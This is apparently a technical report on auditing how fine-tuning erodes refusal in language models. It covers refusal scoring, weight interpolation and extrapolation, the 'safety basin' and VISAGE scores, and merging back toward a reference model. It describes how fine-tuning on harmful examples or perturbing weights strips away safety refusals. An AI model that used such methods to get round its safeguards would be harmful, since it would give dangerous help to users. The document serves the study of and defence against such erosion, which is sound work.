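Greedy decoding can still give different results from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran prompts with five random seeds and found that, depending on the model, 5–12% of them switched between refusal and compliance at temperature 0, and 12–24% did at temperature 1.

### Keyword matches and judges

The auditor can then score refusal in several ways. The first three scores in the table need generated answers, but the auditor can compute the last two directly from the model's token probabilities.

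| Score | What the auditor computes |
|---|---|
| Keyword match | Share of answers that contain a stock refusal phrase |
| Judged refusal | Share of answers that a judge labels as refusals |
| Judged harmfulness | Share of answers that a judge rates as harmful, or their average grade |
| Refusal-opening probability | Probability that the answer begins with a token typical of refusals |
| Refusal loss | Average negative log-probability, per token, of a fixed refusal sentence |

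Keyword matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses refusals phrased in unexpected words. According to *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026), it is least dependable on pretrained models, which do not reliably use the standard phrases. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) instead labelled answers with WildGuard, a trained classifier, and checked the labels by hand.

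An answer with no stock refusal phrase is not necessarily harmful. After one of Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, 96% of answers to harmful requests contained no such phrase, but a judge gave the answers an average harmfulness score of only 1.90 on a scale from 1 to 5.

A judge is usually another language model, which reads the request and the answer together and can apply finer labels. Cao and colleagues used four: refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative in place of the help requested), compliance and incoherent text. Separating compliance from incoherence is especially useful for checkpoints on the line, because a model that has stopped refusing may be helping or producing nonsense.

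Cao and colleagues' two judges agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases for LoRA models, but in only 93.3% for fully fine-tuned ones, where refusal had weakened more. Judging errors may therefore grow as models move away from the reference, and could change the shape of the refusal curve on their own. They had no human labels to check the judges against. An auditor should manually check a sample of answers from each end of the line.

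Some answers get no usable label. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the judge refused to classify 0.5% of responses. If judges refuse mainly on the most explicit answers, excluding those answers makes a model look safer than it is. *A Blank Image* compares a model's answers to the same requests with and without an added image. When an answer in one condition has no verdict, the study also drops the matching answer in the other, so both conditions are at least scored on the same requests. An auditor comparing two models can do the same. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) keeps ambiguous answers in the total but counts them as neither refusal nor compliance.

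### A safe answer is not always a refusal

Treating every answer rated safe as a refusal can be misleading. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for explicit refusal phrases in 91,090 answers to harmful requests, and also rated the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers (10.6%). Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these safe although they contained no refusal phrase, and the other 736 unsafe although they contained one.

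The researchers examined 1,800 answers from models they had fine-tuned on harmful examples with some layers frozen. Of these, 535 were safe but not explicit refusals. These 535 answers were mostly fluent, with a median length of 55 words, and 360 of them included a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal company data, one model repeated the request and added that it was illegal and unethical.

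The choice of score could reverse an auditor's conclusion about such a model. The frozen-layer version of OLMo-2-13B explicitly refused at most 1% of requests, but 161 of its 300 answers were safe non-refusals. An auditor who counted only explicit refusals would report that refusal had vanished, while one who counted all safe answers would report that more than half of it remained. The 10.6% disagreement rate comes from a mixture of intact, damaged and repaired models, so it does not predict the rate for an ordinary fine-tune.

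Judged harmfulness also depends on what a model can do. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, asked 32 models to design toxin-like proteins and used software to check whether the designs were biologically plausible and probably toxic. Ten models refused nothing, but the share of their outputs that passed every check ranged from 0% to 24.4%. A model far along the line could look safer because it has become less competent.

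Harmfulness ratings are even less suitable for harmless prompts, because needless refusals and helpful answers are both harmless text. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* found that Llama Guard usually gave lower over-refusal figures than keyword matching for fine-tuned Gemma models. Refusal as labelled by a judge is probably the best main score for lost refusal, with harmfulness reported separately.

### Checking that refusals are coherent

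A damaged model can produce "I cannot" in the middle of gibberish, so Lee and colleagues count only coherent refusals. An answer qualifies if its first 400 characters match a fixed list of refusal phrases and its perplexity under the original model is below 50. An audit can use the reference model to measure perplexity at every value of α.

A model stuck repeating one refusal phrase can meet this definition, because its text is very predictable and so has low perplexity. Lee and colleagues' stricter version also requires at least 70% of the three-word sequences in an answer to be distinct. Of 28,417 refusals classed as coherent, 1,273 were degenerate, and 90% of those came from a single control experiment that altered the models' internal activity. The check made almost no difference in their main fine-tuning comparisons, but an auditor who builds extrapolated models has more reason to expect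 broken text.

### When every answer is a refusal

The refusal rate saturates at 100%, so it can't show differences between models that refuse every request. For example, two models might both refuse all 500 harmful requests under greedy decoding, even though one gives a refusal opening a probability of 99.99% on each request and the other 55%. A small change in weights could make the second model comply.

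Refusal-opening probability keeps some of the lost information. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) defines it by choosing a set R of tokens that typically begin a model's refusals and adding up their probabilities at the start of the answer. It then takes the log-odds:

P = Σ p(t), summed over the tokens t in R

log-odds = ln [P / (1 − P)]

The two models above have log-odds of 9.2 and 0.2, which makes the difference between them visible. The score also works when refusal is very unlikely. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) points out that the probability of a refusal opening can be very low for every prompt and still differ greatly between harmful and harmless ones.

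The auditor has to choose the tokens for each model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses "I" for Llama-3.1-8B, and "I" and "As" for Qwen3-8B. It finds that most refusals start with these tokens, while almost no compliant answers do. The auditor needs to check this again after fine-tuning, which can change how a model begins all its answers.

This check also needs repeating on new kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues examined 658 rewritten harmless prompts that the original model answered without any detected refusal. The typical probability of "I" as the first token was still about 25%, so relying on that probability alone would have greatly overestimated refusal.

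A longer opening is more specific but still imperfect. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), about 88% of refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct began with "I can't". But when a refused prompt was paired at random with an answered one, the log-probability of "I can't" was higher for the refused prompt only 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

A model can also begin with a refusal and then comply. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a coding model on harmful examples and tested it on 110 harmful requests. For 32 of them, the model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal, but it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of those 32. An auditor should therefore use the opening score alongside full answers, and let the answers run long enough to show whether the model complies after refusing. Cao and colleagues stopped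 answers at 128 tokens, while Lee and colleagues allowed 256 in most tests.

### Refusal loss

Refusal loss takes in a whole sentence instead of the first token. Wang and colleagues fixed the refusal r = "I can't fulfill that request.", which is seven tokens long. They then measured how unlikely the model found each token, given the prompt x and the tokens before it:

L = −(1/7) Σ ln p(r_k | x, r_1 … r_{k−1})

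A lower loss means this refusal is more likely. A test of whether the loss tracks a model's behaviour used 100 harmless instructions rewritten at four levels, each more likely than the last to provoke a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered them before any fine-tuning.

| Average refusal loss | Instructions refused |
|---|---|
| 1.19 | 6% |
| 0.89 | 18% |
| 0.58 | 49% |
| 0.26 | 88% |

The loss and the refusal rate move together, but the loss can't be read as a refusal rate. An average loss of 0.26 over seven tokens corresponds to a probability of about 16% for that exact sentence, far below the 88% of instructions refused, because the model can refuse in many other ways. The experiment also varied the prompts on a fixed model, whereas an audit varies the model on fixed prompts. The auditor should therefore check that the loss and the refusal rate agree along the line, at values of α where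 the refusal rate is well away from 0% and 100%.

The loss can show changes that the refusal rate does not. On the 658 prompts that the model answered without a detected refusal, rewriting made the fixed refusal about ten million times as likely as under the original wording, but still too unlikely to appear.

The main weakness of this measure is that it depends on one sentence. If fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse with "Sorry, I can't do that." instead, the loss on the original sentence may rise even though the model refuses as often as before. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) addresses this by scoring a fixed bank of texts under every model. The bank holds each model's own most frequent refusals, 24 generic refusals, and samples of harmful compliance. All the refusals become more likely if a model has become more inclined to refuse in general, whereas only one does if the model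 has merely learned a stock refusal.

### How precise the scores are

A refusal rate p from n independent prompts has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. The standard error of its log-odds is approximately 1/√[np(1 − p)]. With 500 prompts, these give:

| Refusals | Rate | Standard error of rate | Log-odds | Standard error of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 of 500 | 98% | 0.6 points | 3.89 | 0.32 |
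| 300 of 500 | 60% | 2.2 points | 0.41 | 0.09 |

At 98%, the rate looks more precise but its log-odds are less so, because they depend heavily on only ten non-refusals. The same drop in percentage points can also lower the log-odds by very different amounts, depending on the starting rate. A fall from 98% to 96% lowers them by 0.71, as much as a fall from 60% to about 42%.

Taking the log-odds of a saturated refusal rate does not undo the saturation. If a model refuses all 500 prompts, the log-odds are infinite. *A Blank Image* avoids this by adding 0.5 to the counts. This gives log-odds of 6.9 for 500 refusals out of 500 but 5.3 for 100 out of 100, so the result depends on the number of prompts. Only scores based on token probabilities can show how firmly each model refuses.

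The ordinary standard error also fails when the measured refusal rate is 100%, because it is then zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. For 500 refusals out of 500, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 99.2% to 100%.

Reusing the same prompts for every model makes comparisons more precise. Suppose the reference model refuses 490 of 500 prompts and the fine-tuned model refuses 480. With a different set of prompts for each model, the standard error of the 2-point difference would be 1.1 points and the 95% interval would run from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the loss might be zero.

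Now suppose both models answered the same 500 prompts, and only the reference refused 12 of them while only the fine-tuned model refused 2. The standard error falls to 0.7 points and the interval becomes 0.5 to 3.5. The error is smaller because the effect of prompts that are easy or hard for both models cancels when the scores are subtracted. Miller recommends this paired analysis for any two models that take the same test, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends it to larger groups of models, such as those along a line.

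Extra answers to the same prompt reduce variance less than extra prompts do. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Paraphrases of a question are not independent prompts, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) groups all versions of a question when it estimates the error. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. An auditor can run the same comparison on the reference model before testing anything else.

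These calculations don't cover variation between fine-tuning runs. The points on a refusal curve also aren't independent, because every checkpoint is tested on the same 500 prompts. If those prompts happen to be unusually easy to refuse, the whole curve shifts upward, and it can look smooth even when its height is quite uncertain.

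## Interpolating between the reference and the fine-tuned model

After choosing a test, an auditor can run it on models interpolated between the reference and the fine-tuned model to see whether refusal weakens evenly or drops suddenly.

### Running the sweep

1. Choose a starting grid of coefficients, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. Build θ(α) = θ_ref + ατ for each coefficient.
3. Run the same tests on every model: harmful requests, harmless requests, the coherence check and a score based on token probabilities.
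4. Confirm that the models built at α = 0 and α = 1 score the same as the original checkpoints.
5. Find the two neighbouring coefficients between which the refusal rate changes most, and add a model halfway between them.
6. Repeat step 5 until no two neighbours differ by more than a limit set beforehand, such as 5 percentage points, or until the neighbours that do are only about 0.01 apart.

The second stopping rule is needed because refusal may drop so abruptly that no spacing brings the difference below 5 points. With 500 harmful requests, the first eleven models produce 5,500 answers to score, and the refinement usually adds only a few more models.

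For a LoRA model, the auditor can move along the line by changing the adapter's scaling constant. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a defence against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, offers this as a way for users to trade security against usefulness without retraining. LoRA software usually calls the scaling constant alpha, which can be confused with the interpolation coefficient. If the fine-tuned model's constant is 16, the model at coefficient 0.3 needs a constant of 0.3 × 16 = 4.8.

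Rounding can create a false step in the curve. Suppose both checkpoints are in bfloat16 and fine-tuning moved a weight to the next value the format can store. If the auditor also saves the interpolated models in bfloat16, that weight stays at its reference value until α passes 0.5, then jumps to its fine-tuned value. If many weights behave this way, refusal may seem to hold steady and then drop at the midpoint. Running the interpolated models in 32-bit precision avoids the problem.

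### Three summaries of the curve

Let R(α) be the refusal rate at coefficient α. Three numbers describe most of what an auditor needs from the curve:

- The endpoint difference, L = R(0) − R(1), is the lost refusal.
- The half-loss coefficient, α½, is the smallest α at which the refusal rate has fallen by L/2.
- The area, A = ∫₀¹ [R(0) − R(α)] dα, is the average loss over the whole line. If refusal falls evenly, A equals L/2.

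The auditor can estimate α½ and A by drawing straight lines between neighbouring points on the grid. In this invented example, three fine-tuned models have lost the same amount of refusal.

| Refusal falls | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | L | α½ | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 98% | 88% | 78% | 68% | 58% | 40 | 0.50 | 20.0 |
| Late | 98% | 98% | 97% | 90% | 58% | 40 | 0.84 | 7.3 |
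| Early | 98% | 70% | 62% | 59% | 58% | 40 | 0.18 | 30.8 |

Testing only the two checkpoints could not reveal how these models differ, but the difference matters to a developer who wants to repair them. Moving a quarter of the way back toward the reference would recover 32 of the 40 lost points in the second model, but only 1 in the third.

The area does not measure severity, because the third model has the largest area yet refuses exactly as often as the other two, and nobody will deploy the interpolated models. A coefficient measures distance relative to the norm of τ, so if refusal drops at a certain distance from the reference, a training run that goes twice as far in the same direction will have half the α½. To compare fine-tuned models by distance, the auditor should multiply α½ by the norm of τ.

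When L is only a point or two, α½ depends mostly on noise. An auditor can compute intervals for all three summaries by resampling the prompts many times, keeping each prompt's results for all the models together, and recomputing the curve each time. If the curve crosses the halfway level more than once, the auditor should report every crossing.

### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced the term "safety basin" after testing four models: Vicuna-7B-v1.5, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2, and the chat versions of LLaMA2 7B and LLaMA3 8B. They changed each model's weights in random directions, scaled so that a coefficient of 0.5 changed each layer by half its norm. They took 20 steps along each axis and gave every altered model the first 80 harmful requests in AdvBench, using greedy decoding. They counted an answer as a successful attack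 if it contained no stock refusal phrase.

All four models kept refusing after small changes to their weights, but almost completely stopped refusing once the change passed a certain size. The researchers used the term "safety basin" for the region where the models kept refusing. *AsFT* (2025) later defined it formally as the set of changes, up to fixed limits, that keep the attack success rate below a chosen threshold.

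With 80 requests, each answer changes the attack success rate by 1.25 percentage points. Even if no attack succeeds, the 95% Wilson interval extends to 4.6%, so the floor of a basin may be less flat than it looks. The keyword test also counts gibberish as a successful attack. Peng and colleagues checked for this and found that LLaMA2's text stayed fluent except at coefficients beyond about 0.4 in either direction. At −0.25 it wrote a fluent guide to spreading computer viruses, while at −0.5 and 0.5 it produced disconnected words. The basin also appeared when they used the safety classifier LLaMAGuard 2 or a second set of harmful requests.

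They also interpolated between two real models, the pretrained LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-7B-chat. The two models use different prompt formats, so the researchers tested the whole line twice, once with plain text and once with the chat template. The chat model had a far lower attack success rate both times. With the chat template, however, the pretrained model seems to have repeated the system prompt in some answers, and the keyword test counted the repeated text as a refusal. An auditor could make the same mistake with any model on the line that repeats its instructions, so it helps to read some of the answers.

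Along this line, refusal appears as the weights move toward the chat model, whereas an audit is meant to detect the loss of refusal as they move away from it. Still, with the chat template the curve was flat near the chat model. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work on fine-tuning had suggested that any change to a chat model's weights might break refusal.

### Following a training run along the line

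To see how fine-tuning leaves the basin, Peng and colleagues trained all the weights of LLaMA2-7B-chat on 100 harmful examples for five epochs, or passes through the data, and saved a checkpoint after each. They then projected these checkpoints onto the line from the original model to the final one. In this report's notation, a checkpoint θ_t has the projected coefficient:

α_t = ⟨θ_t − θ_ref, τ⟩ / ‖τ‖²

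where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Random directions would not have worked, because a random direction in billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to the path of training. Each epoch took the model further from the original, and it ended up outside the basin. When the researchers added 100 safe examples to the harmful ones, the fine-tuned model stayed inside the basin and kept refusing.

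Projecting a checkpoint onto the line discards any movement perpendicular to the line. A training checkpoint with α_t = 0.4 is therefore generally a different model from θ(0.4), and its refusal rate may differ too. An auditor who has the intermediate checkpoints should test them directly and compare the results with those for the models on the line. If the refusal rates differ, the refusal curve is not a reliable way to tell when refusal disappeared during training.

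### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues also proposed a score, VISAGE, that summarises how well a model's refusal survives random changes to its weights. In one dimension, it is:

VISAGE = E[S_max − S(α)], with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and S(α) < S_max

S(α) is the attack success rate, S_max is its maximum of 100, and E is the average. The researchers averaged the score over three random directions, after finding that using more hardly changed it. A higher score means that the altered models refuse more. The condition S(α) < S_max excludes models that refuse nothing, so the score mainly reflects the depth of the basin, and a narrow basin could score as high as a wide one.

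They compared the scores of two models with their attack success rates on all 520 AdvBench requests, before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples.

| Model | VISAGE | Before | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

The paper concludes that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance. The evidence is weak, because a meaningless score would rank two models correctly half the time, and the fine-tuned models differ by at most 4 points. The score for Vicuna is also uncertain, because another table in the paper gives 77.37 with the default system prompt. The prompt can matter even more than the model, since removing it lowered the score of Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 from 74.11 to 20.78.

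VISAGE doesn't use τ, so a score for the reference model alone doesn't measure the effect of a particular fine-tuning run. Scores for fine-tuned models may be more informative. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, calculated them for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct after fine-tuning on Dolly. They compared ordinary LoRA with two methods meant to preserve safety, Vaccine and SaLoRA, and with their own method, which restores safety after fine-tuning. The original model gave no harmful answers to their test requests.

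| Method | Harmful answers | VISAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Repair after fine-tuning | 1.5% | 56.1 |

The last two models differ by less than 2 points in harmful answers but by 24 in VISAGE. Testing altered versions of a model can therefore reveal a difference that barely shows when testing the model itself. Bach and colleagues gave no VISAGE score for the original model, so it is unclear how much of that robustness fine-tuning had removed.

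### Half the weight change is not half the loss

If refusal stays steady for most of the line and then drops, the model halfway along may have lost almost no refusal even though it contains half of the weight change. The size of τ is then a poor guide to how much refusal is lost. A developer who tests a model midway through fine-tuning and finds its refusal intact has little assurance that it will stay intact for the rest of the run.

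In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw this pattern during training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly and tracked how far its weights moved in "danger directions", which they had found by training the same model on harmful answers. They used a separate reward model to score the safety of the fine-tuned model's answers. As the movement grew from 0 to about 6, the safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The movement then slowed, but the score fell below 1.0.

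These measurements follow a real training path and use a general safety score, so they don't establish the shape of the refusal curve on the straight line. The researchers also tested straight lines toward versions of each model with extra safety training, estimating the slope at each α from the scores at α ± 0.1. For Qwen3-8B, the slope at α = 0.2 was nearly twice as steep as anywhere else on the grid. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the slope was almost equally steep at 0.4 and 0.5. An auditor therefore can't know in advance where to place the extra models and has to refine the grid from the results.

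A flat curve all the way to α = 1 is harder to interpret, because the fine-tuned model may be well inside the basin or right at its edge. Interpolation cannot distinguish the two cases, since the edge lies beyond the fine-tuned model.

### Basins in other models and directions

Models other than the four that Peng and colleagues tested also have a basin. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found one in the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B, though Mistral's safety basin was much narrower than the other two. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones had wider basins. The 0.5B model had no clear basin and its scores changed smoothly, while the 32B model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's.

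Most usefully for an audit, they also tested Qwen2.5-7B along the directions of three actual weight differences:

- Toward an official variant of the model, Qwen2.5-7B-1M, which they treated as a benign fine-tune, safety held up about as well as in a random direction.
- Toward a version fine-tuned on Alpaca for one epoch, the basin was narrower and its edge sharper.
- Toward a version fine-tuned on harmful AdvBench examples for only ten steps, safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

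The researchers rescaled all three differences to the length of a random change, so their horizontal axis is not α and the fine-tuned models are not at 1. But the rescaling makes the comparison fair, and the comparison shows that weight changes of the same size can have very different effects on safety. A wide basin in random directions therefore does not guarantee that a particular fine-tune is safe.

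Peng and colleagues concluded that only safety has a basin, because they saw no sudden drop when they tested LLaMA2 on algebra, history and foreign policy. Chen and colleagues found basins for mathematics and coding as well, and they attribute the disagreement partly to how the tests were scored. A score that marks each answer right or wrong can stay the same while the underlying probabilities change, whereas a score based on likelihood changes smoothly. They don't think scoring is the whole explanation, because models inside a basin often reworded their answers and still got them right.

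An auditor should therefore plot a score based on token probabilities beside the refusal rate. Suppose the log-odds of a refusal fall evenly from 6 at the reference to −2 at the fine-tuned model. The probability of refusing is then 99.8% at the start, 88% halfway and 12% at the end. An auditor who saw only the refusal rate would think little changed in the first half of the line, although the log-odds fell by 4 in each half.

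### Merging back toward the reference

Developers use interpolation to repair fine-tuned models as well as to study them. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on four harmless tasks, then merged each fine-tuned model with its original. They tried coefficients from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and chose the one that did best on held-out examples of the task, without considering safety. The table gives their results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs. The WildGuard classifier labelled the model's answers to the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used.

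| Task | Task score, original → fine-tuned → merged | Harmful answers, original → fine-tuned → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 61.3 → 67.8 → 69.2 | 1.2% → 12.4% → 6.4% |
| Medical advice | 52.4 → 57.1 → 57.4 | 1.2% → 38.9% → 4.1% |
| Writing code | 71.6 → 74.2 → 75.3 | 1.2% → 11.7% → 4.3% |
| Using tools | 89.8 → 89.9 → 92.7 | 1.2% → 3.5% → 2.4% |

Merging removed 92% of the increase in harmful answers for medical advice and 54% for reasoning, and the task scores rose slightly in every case. Skill and safety evidently change at different rates as the weights move from the reference model to the fine-tuned one. Merging did not always help, though. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 9.1% of the instructions originally, 8.1% after fine-tuning on tool use and 9.4% after merging.

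The study plots the scores for each coefficient but does not list the coefficients used for the merged models in its table. For medical advice, the researchers also merged the models by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc instead of a straight line. The task score, 57.9, was almost the same as with the straight line, but 24.3% of answers were harmful, six times as many. The arc and the line nearly coincide for two models this similar, so the most likely explanation is that the two methods used different coefficients. If so, changing α barely affected the task score but had a large effect on safety.

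Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) published scores at every coefficient in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, though for different behaviours and different models. They interpolated from pretrained models to their instruction-tuned versions and measured accuracy and calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. These are their results for linear interpolation.

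| Coefficient | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, Gemma-3 12B | 0.024 | 0.173 | 0.266 | 0.353 | 0.431 | 0.533 |
| Calibration error, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.147 | 0.192 | 0.266 | 0.451 |
| Hard mathematics, Gemma-3 12B | 16.3% | 32.6% | 43.3% | 48.7% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Hard mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | 22.6% | 25.9% | 29.0% | 32.0% | 34.6% | 49.0% |
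| General knowledge, Gemma-3 12B | 42.4% | 44.1% | 44.0% | 43.2% | 41.4% | 39.8% |

Calibration error rises fairly evenly in Gemma and is halfway through its change at a coefficient of about 0.53. In Qwen, the halfway point is about 0.88, and almost half of the change comes in the last tenth of the line. A curve measured on one pair of models is therefore a poor guide to another pair, even for the same score. Gemma's general knowledge is better in the middle of the line than at either end. An auditor who tested only the two ends would miss this.

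Some of the results are also suspiciously uneven. On IFEval, an instruction-following test, the linear merges of Qwen2.5 7B scored 43% at a coefficient of 0.3, 27% at 0.4, 50% at 0.5 and 33% at 0.6. The spherical merges rose smoothly from 41% to 53% over the same range. The cause is unclear, but an auditor who sees similar jumps in a refusal curve should rebuild those models and read their answers before concluding anything about refusal. Hu and colleagues did not measure refusal, but they warn that merging with a pretrained model could weaken it.

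A developer may also merge a fine-tuned model with the reference before releasing it, which leaves an auditor with only part of the line between the reference and the original fine-tune. If the released model is 60% of the way along that line, the auditor's α = 1 is the developer's α = 0.6. The auditor's curve may then be flat because the drop lies between the released model and the unmerged one. The auditor should ask the developer whether the model was merged, since the two checkpoints alone don't show this.

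## Extrapolating beyond the two checkpoints

Interpolation can't show how far the fine-tuned model is from the edge of the safety basin. An auditor can look for that edge by continuing along the same line to values of α above 1. The auditor can also test the opposite direction by using values below 0.

### What each direction might reveal

In forward extrapolation, the model at α = 1.5 may comply with requests that the fine-tuned model refuses. If so, the fine-tuned model may have been close to complying with them, or further training on the same data might remove its remaining refusals. A forward model might also frequently show behaviour that is too rare in the fine-tuned model for an ordinary test to detect.

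Backward extrapolation can help show whether τ contains something that specifically weakens refusal. If it does, the model at α = −0.5 should refuse more firmly than the reference model. If fine-tuning only did the damage that any weight change of that size would do, moving backward should weaken refusal too. The reference model's refusal rate is often too close to 100% to show an increase, so the auditor needs a score based on token probabilities. The auditor also needs to test harmless requests to check that the backward model isn't just refusing more of everything.

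### Why a straight line adds nothing

Suppose that a refusal score S changes in exactly equal steps along the line:

S(α) = S(0) + α[S(1) − S(0)]

If the log-odds of a refusal are linear in α, the scores of the two original checkpoints determine the score of every interpolated or extrapolated model. For example, if the log-odds are 4 for the reference model (α = 0) and 1 for the fine-tuned model (α = 1), they must be −2 at α = 2 and 7 at α = −1. An auditor who builds and tests those two extrapolated models will therefore learn nothing new about the fine-tuning.

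There is a small statistical exception when the auditor already knows that the score is linear in α. The gap between α = 0 and α = 2 is then twice the gap between the two checkpoints, so half of it is a less noisy estimate of lost refusal. But testing about four times as many prompts on the two checkpoints gives the same improvement without assuming linearity.

Lost refusal is defined as the difference in refusal between the two checkpoints, so the amount is the same whether or not the score curves. Extrapolation can still add information about the loss if the score curves, if both checkpoints score at the limit of the scale, or if the behaviour is too rare to appear in a test of either one.

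Curvature is useful because it can help separate a specific effect of fine-tuning from general damage. The auditor tests models equally far from the reference in both directions and splits the loss into two parts:

specific part = ½ [S(−α) − S(α)]

general part = S(0) − ½ [S(α) + S(−α)]

The two parts add up to the loss, S(0) − S(α). In the example above, suppose the log-odds at α = −1 are 5 instead of 7. Then 2 of the 3 points lost at α = 1 are specific to the direction of τ, and the other point would be lost, on average, by moving either way. The two checkpoints alone are not enough to calculate this split. The general part is not always damage, because a score can also level off when the model already refuses almost as firmly as it can.

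### A worked example

Whether a score is linear depends on the scale. In this invented example, the reference model refuses 98% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model refuses 60%. The table extends a straight line through those two results, first in refusal rates and then in log-odds.

| α | Straight line in rates | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 136% | 99.94% |
| −0.5 | 117% | 99.6% |
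| 0 | 98% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 90% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 1.5 | 41% | 21% |
| 2 | 22% | 4.4% |

The line in rates soon gives impossible values, such as a refusal rate of 136%. The line in log-odds always gives rates between 0% and 100%, but it could still be wrong.

The uncertainty also grows with distance. The log-odds are 3.89 at the reference and 0.41 at the fine-tuned model, so a straight line gives 2 × 0.41 − 3.89, or about −3.08, at α = 2. With 500 prompts for each model, the standard errors at the two checkpoints are 0.32 and 0.09. If the two samples are independent, the standard error at α = 2 is √(4 × 0.09² + 0.32²), or about 0.37, and the 95% interval for the refusal rate is about 2% to 9%. This interval accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that the log-odds don't follow a straight line.

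The auditor can compare the two lines using a model between the checkpoints. At α = 0.5 the lines differ by 11 points, and testing 500 prompts would measure the refusal rate to within about 3 or 4 points. A result near 90% would favour the log-odds line, while 97% would fit neither line and suggest that most of the drop in refusal comes after α = 0.5. Extrapolating backward is far less useful. If the log-odds are linear, the model at α = −1 fails to refuse about 1 request in 1,600, so there is a 73% chance that it refuses all 500 prompts.

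The two checkpoints show that the fine-tuned model has lost 38 points of refusal, and this figure stays the same whether the model at α = 2 refuses 4% of requests or 50%. If that model refused 50%, the auditor would learn that most of the loss had already happened by α = 1.

### When both models refuse everything

Extrapolation looks most promising when the refusal rate has saturated. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same reference model, and both fine-tuned models refuse all 500 harmful requests, so lost refusal is zero for each. The auditor extrapolates forward and finds that the refusal rate falls below half at α = 1.3 for model A and at α = 3 for model B.

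This could mean that fine-tuning moved A closer than B to the point where refusal fails. A is 77% of the way from the reference to that point along its own line (1 ÷ 1.3), and B is 33% of the way along its line. If later training continued in the same direction, A would have less far to go.

However, the two fine-tuning runs may have moved the weights by different amounts. If τ has a norm of 10 for A and 1 for B, A stops refusing after its weights move a further distance of 3 and B after a further 2, so B is more fragile by this measure. The auditor should report both the coefficient and the distance, because the coefficient measures how much more of the same fine-tuning it would take to remove the refusals, and the distance measures how much the weights would have to change.

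A margin describes only what happens along one line and does not measure how much refusal a model has lost. A's margin of 0.3 does not mean that A has lost 77% of its refusal, or that users have a 77% chance of getting a harmful answer. B's larger margin does not show that B would withstand a differently worded request or training on other data.

A score based on token probabilities might show the same difference without extrapolation. Suppose the average log-odds of a refusal opening are 6.5 for the reference, 1.5 for A and 4.3 for B. A straight line from the reference value through each model's value reaches zero at α = 1.3 for A and just under 3 for B, so the auditor could have ranked the models from the original checkpoints alone. Such scores vary widely in practice. In five models that Tian and colleagues fine-tuned on harmful data, the probability of a refusal opening fell from between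 0.52 and 0.92 to between 0.03 and 0.07, and a defence used during training kept it between 0.34 and 0.77. Extrapolation therefore has to outperform this simpler measure as well as the refusal rate.

There is good evidence that equal refusal rates can hide real differences. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, gave Llama 2 7B safety training with four different amounts of data, from 22,500 to 65,600 examples. A judge then rated at most 1 of 100 answers to harmful requests as fully harmful, whichever version it came from. After the same fine-tuning on school mathematics problems, the figures were:

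| Safety training examples | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | Harmful answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 22,500 | 0% | 53% |
| 32,800 | 0% | 32% |
| 45,000 | 1% | 36% |
| 65,600 | 0% | 15% |

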